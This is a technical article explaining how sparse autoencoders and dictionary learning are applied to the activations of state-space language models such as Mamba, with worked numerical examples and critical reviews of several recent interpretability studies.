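# Sparse autoencoders and dictionary learning on the activations of state-space models

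## State-space models, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network as a short list of active parts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute and how, use SAEs because the individual numbers inside a language model seldom have one clear meaning. Most of their work concerns transformers, the design behind nearly every well-known language model. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token (a word or a piece of one) and retrieves information from these records through attention, which scores each earlier token against the current one. A state-space model (SSM) keeps only a fixed-size memory, which it updates at each token by a recurrence that is linear in the memory. Mamba is the best-known SSM for language. SAEs were developed on transformers, and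 it is an open question whether they also find real features in SSMs. The literature on this question is small and recent.

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) explains the tradeoff between attention and SSMs in terms of compression. Attention does not compress the past at all, which makes it effective but also compute-intensive. An SSM uses a constant amount of compute per token, but loses any information that does not fit into its memory.

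### The recurrence

Two equations describe one channel of an SSM:

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

Here x_t is the input at token t, a single number. The recurrent state h_t is a list of N numbers that serves as the memory. A_t sets how much of each old number is kept, and the write, B_t x_t, is what the token adds to the memory. C_t reads the memory out, and the last term, D x_t, passes the current input directly to the output.

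Papers often drop that last term. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (Gu, Goel and Ré, 2021), which introduced the S4 model that Mamba builds on, includes it once and then sets D to zero, because the term amounts to a skip connection and is easy to compute. Gu and Dao leave it out of their equations. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) restores it in its description of the Mamba layer, and anyone who records activations should include it too. The output y_t combines information from the model's memory with a copy of the current input, so a pattern in y_t is not by itself evidence about what the model remembers.

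Writing out the recurrence for three tokens, from an empty memory, gives

h_3 = B_3 x_3 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1.

The memory is a sum of past writes, each shrunk by every A that came after it. There is no nonlinear function between one state and the next. This helps interpretability because one can calculate exactly how much of token 1 remains at token 3.

A Mamba layer adds a few steps around this recurrence. It takes a vector from the residual stream, the running vector per token that every layer reads from and adds to, and projects it into a larger number of channels. A short convolution then blends each channel with its values at the last few tokens, and the recurrence runs on each channel separately. The layer multiplies the result by a gate, projects it, and adds it to the residual stream. The part that passes information between tokens is called the mixer. Because the convolution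 comes before the recurrence, a write at one token can already carry information about the few tokens before it.

The small Mamba model that Wang and colleagues studied has 24 layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Gu and Dao's design doubles that width inside each layer, to 1,536 channels. Each channel has 16 numbers of memory, so one layer's recurrent state holds 24,576 numbers, 32 times as many as the residual stream. Most SAE work on Mamba studies the residual stream rather than the recurrent state.

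### What the step size does

In S4 the matrices A and B are the same at every token. Mamba computes B_t, C_t and a step size Δ (delta) from the token itself. Δ then enters both halves of the update through a fixed formula, in which A and B without subscripts are the parameters before this conversion:

A_t = exp(ΔA)

B_t = (ΔA)⁻¹ (exp(ΔA) − I) ΔB

The simplest case has one number of memory, A = −1 and B = 1. The formulas then shrink to A_t = e^(−Δ) and B_t = 1 − e^(−Δ). Gu and Dao prove that the recurrence in this case is an old-fashioned gate,

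h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t,

where g_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token. A large Δ pushes g_t towards 1: the old memory goes and the new input replaces it. A small Δ pushes g_t towards 0, and the token passes by almost without trace.

Suppose three tokens arrive with inputs 10, 4 and 6, the memory starts at zero, and C = 1 and D = 0.5.

| Token | Input x | Δ | Share of old memory kept | Write | Memory h | Output y |
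|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.303 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 9.00 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.105 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 8.50 | 10.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 7.25 | 10.25 |

The second token has a small Δ, as a filler word might, and barely changes the memory. At the end, token 1 still accounts for 9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.05 of the 7.25. If token 2 had token 1's large step size instead, the memory would be 4.5 after token 2 and 5.25 at the end. Token 1 would account for only 0.45 of that final value, because token 2's larger step size would have erased most of token 1's contribution.

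In real Mamba layers, forgetting and writing are less tightly linked. B_t gives the model separate control over what it writes, and the N numbers of a channel have different values of A, so they fade at different speeds. By default, A is initialised to −1, −2, −3 and so on. With Δ = 0.1, the first number keeps 90% of its content per token and the sixteenth keeps 20%. Gu and Dao start training with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, so a write to the first number loses half its strength in about 7 to 690 tokens.

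In the Selective Copying test, a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. Gu and Dao report that an S4 layer, whose decay is fixed, scored 18.3%. Replacing it with a selective layer, whose decay depends on the token, raised the score to 97.0% in the same ungated architecture. The task is synthetic, and they designed the selective mechanism with such tasks in mind, but the gap is strong evidence that a memory with fixed decay cannot retain some tokens and discard others based on their content.

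### Other kinds of memory

Several later models keep the linear recurrence but change the memory. They are easiest to compare when the memory is written as a matrix S that stores values under keys. At each token, the model computes a key vector k_t and a value vector v_t and adds their outer product, v_t k_tᵀ, to S. It reads from the memory by multiplying S by a query vector. The key, value and query correspond to B_t, x_t and C_t, respectively.

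Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, reduced A_t in Mamba-2 to a single number per head, a head being a group of channels, typically 64 or 128, that share one memory matrix:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

They accept a slight loss of expressive power in return for speed, and the speed allows a memory eight or more times the size of Mamba's. The price is that everything in a head fades together. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, object that such a model cannot forget one association without weakening all the others. Their Gated DeltaNet adds a term that erases along the current key:

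S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The "delta" in Gated DeltaNet refers to the delta rule, a classical way to correct an error, and is unrelated to Mamba's Δ. Suppose two perpendicular keys of length 1 have the values 8 and 5 stored under them, and a new value of 2 arrives for the first key. Mamba-2 with α = 0.5 ends with 6 under the first key and 2.5 under the second. Gated DeltaNet with α = β = 1 ends with 2 and 5, because it replaces the first value and leaves the second unchanged.

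Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, go further in the same direction. RWKV-7 has a separate decay rate for each key channel, and it can erase along a different key from the one it writes under. Each head keeps a 64 × 64 matrix. Each decay rate is at least about 0.55, so decay alone removes at most about 45% of a channel per token; faster removal has to come from the erasing term.

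| Model | What fades at each token | Can it erase one entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Every number at its own rate | No |
| Mamba-2 | The whole head at one rate | No |
| Gated DeltaNet | The whole head at one rate | Yes, along the current key |
| RWKV-7 | Each key channel at its own rate | Yes, along a separate removal key |

These differences affect how well the models retrieve information. Yang and colleagues tested whether models with 1.3 billion parameters could find a passkey hidden in 8,000 tokens of repetitive text. Mamba-2 succeeded 30.4% of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8%, and the older DeltaNet, which erases but has no general decay, 98.8%. When they hid a number in 4,000 tokens of text instead, DeltaNet fell to 18.6%, against 56.2% for Mamba-2 and 92.2% for Gated DeltaNet. Erasing helps a model retrieve a single fact from repetitive text, but without decay its memory fills up with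 everything else it reads. A method for reading features out of Mamba's memory may therefore not work unchanged on the other models.

State-space model designs are still changing. *Mamba-3* (2026) uses complex-valued transitions, which let a stored quantity rotate as well as shrink, whereas Gu and Dao had used real numbers by default. Large general-purpose models now also combine recurrent layers with attention. Qwen lists 64 layers for its Qwen3.5 27B, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, so 48 of the layers are recurrent. The model's residual stream is 5,120 numbers wide.

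### Superposition

Interpreting a network by checking when each unit is active works badly, because a single unit can respond to unrelated inputs. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has units and gives each feature a direction across many units.

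A toy case shows how this can work. Let two units carry three features, say French text, computer code and dates, and let the features point in three directions 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0), code = (−0.5, 0.87), dates = (−0.5, −0.87).

The second unit on its own is high for code, low for dates and zero for French, so it doesn't match any sensible concept. Using the three directions works better. When only French is present, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding the negative values gives exactly the right reading. When French and code are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right pair but at half strength. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero. So a network can represent more features than it has units, as long as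 few of them occur together.

Interference is much milder in a space of realistic width. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in magnitude, compared with 0.5 in the toy case, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions is far larger than 768. The case for SAEs rests on the claims that concepts correspond to directions and that networks use almost-perpendicular directions to hold more concepts than dimensions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe both claims as hypotheses in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

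An SSM's residual stream is crowded in the same way as a transformer's. Its recurrent state is also crowded over time, because writes from many tokens add up in one matrix. Yang and colleagues point out that the number of orthogonal keys cannot exceed the key dimension. A head with 64 key channels can therefore hold at most 64 such keys, and a context of 2,000 tokens will exceed that many times over unless most tokens write almost nothing. The sum of the writes might be hard to read even if each write were easy to read alone.

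### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, the natural next step is to recover the directions. Dictionary learning does this from the activations alone. It approximates each activation x by D a, where D is now a dictionary (not the skip weight of the recurrence) whose columns are the atoms, and a is the code, a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. The method chooses the dictionary and all the codes together to minimise

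‖x − D a‖² + λ ‖a‖₁, summed over the activations.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the size of the code, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. The atoms have a fixed length because otherwise making them longer and the coefficients smaller would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Without the penalty, the problem has no unique answer when there are more atoms than dimensions. For example, if the three toy directions are the atoms and the activation is (1, 0), the code (1, 0, 0) reproduces it exactly. So does (0, −1, −1), which subtracts the "code" and "dates" directions, because the three atoms sum to zero. The first code has a total size of 1 and the second has a total size of 2, so the first has the lower penalty. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients. With λ = 0.2, the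 best coefficient for French is 0.9, because lowering it from 1 to 0.9 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error.

A sparse representation can also be wrong. When French and code are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), which is also exactly minus one times the dates direction. Ordinary sparse coding chooses the dates answer because its total coefficient size is 1, compared with 2 for the correct answer. Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out the wrong answer here.

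Finding the code takes the most computation. For each activation, a standard algorithm starts from a = 0, takes a small step that reduces the error, moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, and repeats until the code barely changes. With a dictionary of 24,576 atoms in 768 dimensions, the size that Wang and colleagues used, comparing one activation with every atom takes about 19 million multiplications. A search of a hundred steps takes at least a hundred times as many for every token.

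An SAE replaces the search with a single pass through a learned encoder. In the form that Templeton and colleagues give, the encoder computes one coefficient for each latent, a latent being one unit of the SAE's hidden layer:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone; other activation functions are possible. The decoder adds up the atoms d_i with these coefficients, plus a constant vector c:

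x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts w, b, d and c to minimise the average over activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖.

The factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the atom, closes the same loophole that fixing the length closes in dictionary learning. Apart from this factor and the sign restriction, the objective is the same as the one above. The code now comes from an encoder that computes only one step, which has the form of the first step of the iterative search but uses weights that training can adjust freely.

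Stopping after one step makes the encoder less accurate. If the encoder in the toy case multiplies each dot product by a weight w and adds a bias b, it is exact for French alone only when w + b = 1, and exact for French and code together only when 0.5w + b = 1. The only solution to both equations is w = 0 and b = 1, which makes every latent active on every input. An iterative search restricted to non-negative codes comes close in both cases if λ is small enough. An SAE's one-step encoder has some error per token, but it takes little enough compute to run on millions of tokens. Poor reconstruction may therefore come from the dictionary or only from the encoder.

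The loss also contains no term for meaning. It rewards accurate reconstruction from small codes, and researchers hope that these codes correspond to features, the properties of the input or the computation that people would recognise. Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture what the model computes.

In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field fitted sparse codes to patches of natural photographs and obtained dictionary atoms that looked like short oriented edges, much like the preferred stimuli of cells in the visual cortex. In 2009 Julien Mairal and colleagues published an online version of dictionary learning, which can handle large datasets because it updates the dictionary from small batches. According to Shu and colleagues, the first SAEs on transformer language models followed in late 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic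 and OpenAI applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The largest of the Claude dictionaries had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on the average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In October 2024 Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream after each of Mamba's 24 layers, to their knowledge the first such work on Mamba. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2009 method to the codes that an SAE produced from Mamba's activations.

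### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory recur in this literature. Sunku Mohan and colleagues use both to describe how a model uses its features and what changes when they remove a layer.

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, measures in bits how evenly a probability distribution spreads over its outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits because its result is more predictable.

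The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from a reference distribution p. It is defined as KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log₂(p_i / q_i) and is zero only when the two are equal. If a coin is fair but a forecaster gives heads a 90% probability, the divergence is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits per toss. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.53 bits, so a reported KL value means little unless the reader knows which distribution came first. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats.

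## Recording activations and training a sparse autoencoder on them

An SAE can only find features present in the activations it is trained on, so the first decision is which activations to record. A Mamba layer has five candidates. The sizes below are for one layer of Mamba-130M, the smallest public Mamba language model.

| Recording site | Numbers per token | What it can show | What it leaves open |
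|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 768 | What the next layer can read | Which layer added it, and from which token it came |
| Mixer output | 768 | What this layer adds | Whether the content came from memory or from the current token |
| Recurrent state | 24,576 | What the layer has kept from the past | Which token wrote it, and whether a later token will read it |
| Single write | 24,576 | What one token adds to the memory | How long the addition lasts, and whether a later token will read it |
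| Step size Δ | 1,536 | How strongly a token overwrites the memory | What the token writes |

*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (Hossain, Logan and colleagues, 2025) also lists a smaller memory of 1,536 × 4 numbers that holds the short convolution's most recent inputs. A recording of the recurrent state alone does not include these inputs.

Researchers usually record activations from the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues did so for Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because the residual stream is smaller than the alternative they considered and partly to reduce the problem of features that several layers build jointly. They recorded halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features.

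The argument from size is much stronger for Mamba. An SAE with 16 latents per input dimension has 12,288 latents on the residual stream, and its encoder and decoder together have 2 × 768 × 12,288 ≈ 18.9 million weights. At the same ratio, an SAE on one layer's recurrent state has 393,216 latents and 2 × 24,576 × 393,216 ≈ 19.3 billion weights, about 150 times as many as Mamba-130M. The input and the dictionary are each 32 times as large, so the SAE has 1,024 times as many weights.

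Storage is also a problem. At two bytes per number, 100 million tokens of one layer's residual stream take up 154 gigabytes, and the recurrent states for the same tokens take up 4.9 terabytes. Gu and Dao's fast implementation computes the states in a small, fast part of the GPU's memory, keeps only the outputs, and recomputes the states when training needs them. Recording the states therefore requires either a slower implementation or rerunning the recurrence from saved inputs and step sizes.

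A single write can be stored as far fewer numbers than it contains. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly simplified update in which each number written is the product of Δ, the channel's input and one of the 16 entries of B_t. The write is then the outer product of a list of 1,536 numbers and a list of 16, so 1,552 numbers determine all 24,576. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) uses the same kind of structure in newer recurrent models and gives each atom the shape of a write.

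The step sizes are even easier to record, but they contain less independent information than their number suggests, because Gu and Dao compute them by projecting each token through a narrow layer and expanding the result to all channels. The step sizes show when the model writes to its state and when it discards earlier contents, and one can often plot them directly without training an SAE.

There is also a way to make the mixer's output more informative. Before the gate, the output of the recurrence splits exactly into three parts:

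y_t = C_t A_t h_(t−1) + C_t B_t x_t + D x_t

Only the first part comes from the stored past. In the earlier example with inputs 10, 4 and 6, the output at the third token was 10.25, of which 4.25 came from memory, 3 from the new write and 3 from the skip term. Recording the first part separately adds 1,536 numbers per token and removes most of the doubt about where a feature came from. Some doubt remains because C_t depends on the current token and the convolution has already mixed a few neighbouring tokens.

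### Sampling from a recurrent memory

Successive states of a memory are similar because each is the previous state, slightly faded, plus one write. Suppose a number in the memory retains a fraction *a* of its value at each token, and the writes are independent and equally large on average. Its values k tokens apart then have a correlation of a^k. With a = 0.9, the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring tokens and 0.12 between tokens 20 apart. With a = 0.999, it is still 0.90 between tokens 100 apart.

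A large recording can therefore contain little independent data. For estimating an average, n correlated states are about as informative as n(1 − a)/(1 + a) independent ones. A million states are equivalent to about 53,000 independent ones if a = 0.9, and about 500 if a = 0.999. It is better to take a few positions from each of many documents than every position from a few documents, and to shuffle the activations thoroughly before forming training batches. This problem is usually milder in the residual stream, because each vector there starts from the current token's embedding.

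The numbers in the state also tend to grow with position, because the state starts empty and accumulates writes. Under the same assumptions, a number with a = 0.999 is typically 6.6 times as large at token 1,000 as at token 10. The squared error at the later position then counts about 44 times as much, so training will give little weight to the beginnings of documents.

*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) examines eight heads in one layer of Mamba-2 370M and finds that, after 8,000 tokens, three of them still retain more than 99% of what the first token wrote to the state. The mean and variance of the state explode beyond the length of the model's training sequences, so recordings should stay within that length, which was 2,048 tokens for Gu and Dao's main language models. The average size of the activations should also be plotted against position before training on them.

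Latents trained on the recurrent state are also harder to interpret. The standard method is to collect the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly and read the text around them, but these latents may fire because of a word hundreds of tokens earlier. In the three-token example, the final memory of 7.25 consists of 4.05 from token 1, 0.20 from token 2 and 3.00 from token 3. A latent with a weight of 1 on this memory and a bias of −5 fires at token 3 with a strength of 2.25. Without token 1, the memory would be 3.20 and the latent would not fire, so a person who studied only token 3 would misinterpret the latent.

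One can calculate such shares exactly for any latent on the state, but only within one layer, because in deeper layers the input at a token already contains information that earlier layers brought from other tokens.

Finally, the training and test data must come from different documents. If one assigns individual positions at random, the state at token 500 may land in the training set and the nearly identical state at token 501 in the test set. The test error will then be close to the training error even if the SAE has only memorised the document. Joining documents end to end causes a related leak, because the state can carry over from one document to the next. Gu and Dao point out that a selective model can reset its state at a boundary by choosing a large Δ, but it is not guaranteed to do so, so it is safer to reset the state at the start of each document.

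### Training step by step

Training begins with normalising the activations. Templeton and colleagues multiply them all by one constant, chosen so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. The scale matters because of the L1 penalty on the total size of the coefficients. If all activations double, the squared error grows fourfold but the penalty only doubles, so the same λ produces a less sparse code. Their λ of 5 is therefore meaningful only for activations normalised in the same way.

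*Beyond Task Success* (2026), which trains SAEs on robot-control models, normalises more aggressively. It subtracts a learned centre and the activation's own mean, then divides by the length of what remains, so that every input has length 1. On a recurrent state, this would remove the growth with position, but also any information about how much the memory holds. Rescaling the whole state by a single constant doesn't correct differences within it either. If two numbers in the state receive equal writes, one that keeps 90% of its content per token settles at about five times the variance of one that keeps 20%. Squared error therefore gives more weight to the numbers that decay slowly, unless one rescales each number separately.

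After normalisation, each training step encodes a batch of activations, decodes the result, measures the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The main choice is how to keep the code sparse, and there are four common ways.

An L1 penalty controls sparsity only indirectly, through λ, so reaching a desired L0 (the average number of non-zero coefficients per input) means trying several values of λ. The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain non-zero.

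TopK drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients. This sets L0 in advance and avoids shrinking the coefficients it keeps, but it gives every activation the same number of latents. That suits a recurrent state poorly, because the state contains one write after the first token and hundreds later.

BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch. If one activation has readings of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, another has readings of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, and k is 2, TopK keeps two from each. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so the first activation gets three latents and the second gets one. This is useful if the first activation is more complex, but the extra latent isn't justified if the activation is larger only because it comes from late in a document. After training, there may be no batch to compare with, so a fixed threshold is used instead.

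JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 0.6 stays 0.6. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would also set the first to 0, but would reduce the second to 0.1. A small change in the JumpReLU threshold usually doesn't change the output, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and training has to use an approximation. The loss typically penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

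All four use an encoder that computes every latent at once, which can increase the reconstruction error when atoms overlap. For example, if the activation is x = (1.0, 0.5), the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), and the encoder's weights equal the atoms, then the three latents are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.1. The largest latent alone gives 1.1 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.88, 0.66), with a squared error of 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. Adding the second largest gives (1.88, 0.66), and the squared error rises to 0.88² + 0.16² = 0.80.

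| Latents in use | Squared error with the best coefficients | Squared error with the encoder equal to the atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.21 |

The first and third atoms overlap, and the encoder counted the shared part twice. The correct coefficients for this pair are 0.33 and 0.83. An encoder can learn to produce them by giving the first latent the weights (1, −1.33) and the third (0, 1.67), so that the first latent subtracts what the third already covers. But these weights are right only for mixtures of those two atoms. On the activation (0, 1), which the second atom alone reproduces exactly, the third latent would be 1.67 when it should be 0. As in the earlier toy case, the trained weights have to be a compromise. Overlap is probably a bigger problem in the recurrent state than in the residual stream, because the recurrent state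 is more crowded.

The table is also a small version of the error-against-L0 curve that one should use to judge an SAE. Error means little without L0, because a code with more active latents can usually reconstruct more. To compare methods fairly, one should train several SAEs with each method at different values of λ or k, plot error against L0, and compare the curves at equal L0. The gap between the table's two error columns comes entirely from the encoder. One can measure the same gap in a real SAE by keeping its atoms fixed and searching for better coefficients on a few thousand activations. If the error falls sharply, the dictionary is better than the SAE's original error suggested.

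Some latents stop firing during training. A latent that is zero on every input receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it cannot recover. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it does not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this definition, about 2% of the latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE therefore had fewer than 12 million working latents.

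Dead latents can be restarted by pointing their atoms at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Roy and colleagues do this every six passes through the data. *Beyond Task Success* and Young both add a loss that trains the inactive latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. Neither method is reliable on recurrent states. Even with this loss, Young ended with 316 live atoms out of 2,048 at his main recording site.

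The right dictionary size depends on the amount of data and compute. Templeton and colleagues found that the compute needed for training grows with the number of latents times the number of steps, and that as compute increases, the best number of latents grows somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They also found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. A latent for something that occurs on one token in 10,000 gets about 20 examples in a sample of 200,000 tokens, and about 10,000 in a sample of 100 million.

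### What Mamba's memory retains

An SAE trained on the recurrent state can only find information that the state still contains. Hossain and colleagues studied what Mamba's state retains, using a non-sparse autoencoder with no dictionary. A frozen, pretrained Mamba processes a passage. A second copy of the model, the decoder, starts from the first copy's final recurrent and convolution states and is trained to reproduce the passage. They used models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters and trained separate decoders for different passage lengths, from 4 to 256 tokens, on 282 million tokens of text.

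Hossain and colleagues scored the results with ROUGE F1, which measures the overlap between the original and the copy on a scale up to 100. Mamba-130M's score fell from 98.6 for 4-token passages to 85.0 at 128 tokens and 66.6 at 256. Across 24 layers, the two memories hold 737,280 numbers, or 2,880 for each token of a 256-token passage, so the drop is not due to lack of space. More likely, it occurs because training to predict the next token does not require a model to preserve the exact wording of its input. The researchers likewise present their results as facts about the pretrained models, not as limits of the architecture.

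The losses varied with the model and the type of text. On news text, Mamba-130M's decoder omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of organisation names, while the decoder for the 1.4-billion-parameter model omitted 22.7% and 12.3%. At 256 tokens, the smaller model scored 41.6 on mathematics problems and 69.7 on general web text. It scored 65.3 on tweets in Standard American English and 59.7 on versions of the same tweets in African American Vernacular English. When a passage consisted of one repeated token, the decoder nearly always produced the right token, but for passages longer than 4 tokens it typically continued to the 300-token limit.

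Rarity may explain part of this pattern. In a sample of the training text, each distinct number appeared 14 times on average, and each distinct determiner (such as "the") about 16,000 times. Determiners had the lowest omission rate. This is only a correlation across ten parts of speech, and Hossain and colleagues could not run the same check for dialects.

The paper acknowledges that when the decoder fails to reproduce a number, the memory may have lost it or the decoder may not have learned to decode it. The decoder can also reproduce a word the memory has lost, because it is itself a language model and can predict a missing "the" from context, though not a missing "57". Some of the gap between common words and numbers may therefore exist because common words are easier to predict. The most extreme result, a score of 0.5 on random sequences of numbers against 66.5 on ordinary text, is open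 to both objections because the decoder never trained on such sequences.

Hossain and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that it reproduces earlier findings, including that Mamba forgets old tokens first. According to the paper's text, the decoder omits tokens at the beginning of a passage up to six times as often as those at the end, but according to the caption of the figure it cites, later positions have more errors. These could both be true of different measures, since one early error in a copy can shift everything after it. As published, though, the figure does not support the claim that old tokens are forgotten first.

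After 256 tokens, the state of a small Mamba model could well contain an SAE latent for "a number appeared recently", but latents that identify which number it was are much less likely.

### Features of a Mamba trained on financial data

Roy and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from a Mamba model, and their results are mainly cautionary. The six-layer model learned to predict five-day returns from daily data on fifty large US companies between 2004 and 2025. They wanted to know whether it represents bull, bear and sideways markets. They labeled the days with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that sorts a series into a few unobserved states.

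In an earlier version of the study, a classifier that read the SAE's latents recovered these labels with an F1 of 1.00 because of two leaks. Some of the model's inputs overlapped with the variables that defined the labels, and the model was also trained to predict the same labels as a secondary task. Either leak alone gave an F1 of only about 0.37 to 0.40, so the perfect score needed both. With both leaks closed, F1 fell to 0.398, compared with 0.435 for logistic regression on the raw inputs and 0.364 for an SAE on an untrained Mamba. On labels unrelated to the inputs, the latents scored 0.343 and random features scored 0.315.

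More studies should include the comparison with an untrained network. A Mamba with random weights still mixes its inputs over time, so an SAE will find some structure in its activations. Only the difference between the trained and untrained models is evidence of learning, and here it was 0.034.

The study may be weak evidence about SAEs on recurrent states in general, because its SAEs had little training data for their size. The SAEs for the six layers each had 8,192 inputs and 32,768 latents. Their input was apparently the whole recurrent state, since 8,192 is 512 channels times 16. Each SAE had about 537 million weights but was trained on 50,000 samples, which contain only 410 million numbers in total. The samples also overlapped heavily, because the model's inputs are windows of 60 trading days, and the number of windows implies that consecutive ones share 59 days.

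Only 67 to 69 latents per layer were alive after training. The SAEs used TopK with k = 32, so if all 32 active latents were live ones, each input activated almost half of the live latents, and the code was sparse only relative to the full dictionary, including the dead latents.

The step sizes provided clearer evidence. Averaged over channels, Δ differed between market types by at most 0.0075, from a base of about 0.72. A number in the state with A = −1 would keep roughly 48.4% of its content per day in a bear market and 48.8% in a bull market. Roy and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that particular layers detect crises or filter noise.

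They also report that removing the live latents of the last layer raised the prediction error by 0.122, while removing as many random latents raised it by 0.00002. The gap is unsurprising, because nearly all of the random latents must have been dead, and removing a dead latent changes nothing. They claim only that the live latents are connected to the output, since the model had no skill at predicting returns.

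A few latents did track indicators that were not among the inputs. The strongest had a correlation of 0.79 with an index of financial stress. Roy and colleagues think these latents may simply encode market volatility, which rises and falls with such indices. They also trained smaller SAEs of equal size on the final activations of Mamba and a comparable transformer. They counted 115 latents selective for market type in Mamba and 20 in the transformer. They draw no conclusion about which model is better, because neither can classify markets once the leaks are closed.

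### Predicting a layer's output

An SAE describes a vector but does not explain how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same two-layer form but is trained to predict a layer's output from its input. In transformers, researchers train transcoders on the layers that process each token separately. Mamba has no such layers, since each Mamba layer both processes tokens and moves information between them. The blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* therefore trains a transcoder, called a MambaCoder, to predict the entire layer's output from the residual stream at the current token.

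The MambaCoder cannot do this in general, because the layer's output depends on its memory, which is not part of the MambaCoder's input. In the three-token example, the third input is 6 and the output is 10.25. If the first input had been 0 instead of 10, the output would have been 6.2. The MambaCoder receives only the 6, so it must give the same output in both cases. If the cases are equally common, its best output is 8.225, with a squared error of 4.1 each time. Neither training nor a larger dictionary can reduce this error. The post calls the mixing of the two kinds of processing a minor issue in practice, arguing that most information moves between tokens before the last layer. It reports neither reconstruction error nor L0, which would show how large the problem is.

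The post combines two formulas to trace where a feature comes from. A MambaCoder latent's influence on a latent in a later layer is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its atom with the later latent's encoder weights. For influence across tokens, the post expands the recurrence into a sum over past tokens, treats each channel as a separate head, and approximates the convolution and the gate by simple rescaling.

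The published formula for influence across tokens wrongly multiplies a token's write by every decay factor from that token onwards, including the token's own. In the recurrence, only the later factors decay the write. The error is largest for the tokens that matter most, because a large step size means both a strong write and a small decay factor. In the three-token example, the formula would give 0.405 for the first token's contribution instead of 4.05. The formula also omits the projection from the channels back to the residual stream. Both errors are in the post's written derivation, and its code may handle both steps correctly.

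The post's example is a latent for food and hunger in a four-layer Mamba trained on simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicts "excited". If a sentence about eating toast for breakfast comes first, the latent fires and the model predicts "hungry" instead. Switching the latent on artificially produces "hungry" without that sentence, and also turns story openings towards meals and kitchens. The tracing method leads back through channel 920 of the first layer to the word "eat".

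This is reasonable evidence that the atom's direction promotes words about food, but weaker evidence that the model relies on this latent, because the post does not report the effect of removing it. The example also suits the method, because the first layer had already carried "eat" to the final token, where the MambaCoder in the next layer could read it from the residual stream. The MambaCoder could not have read a feature that the next layer itself retrieved from memory.

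### Available tools and trained SAEs

Researchers can often download a trained SAE for a transformer, but for Mamba they mostly have to train their own. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used a public SAE for its transformer but found no robust public SAE for the middle layers of Mamba-130M, so it trained one with an L1 penalty and 12,288 latents. Young has released code and trained checkpoints for WriteSAE, but these are for newer architectures.

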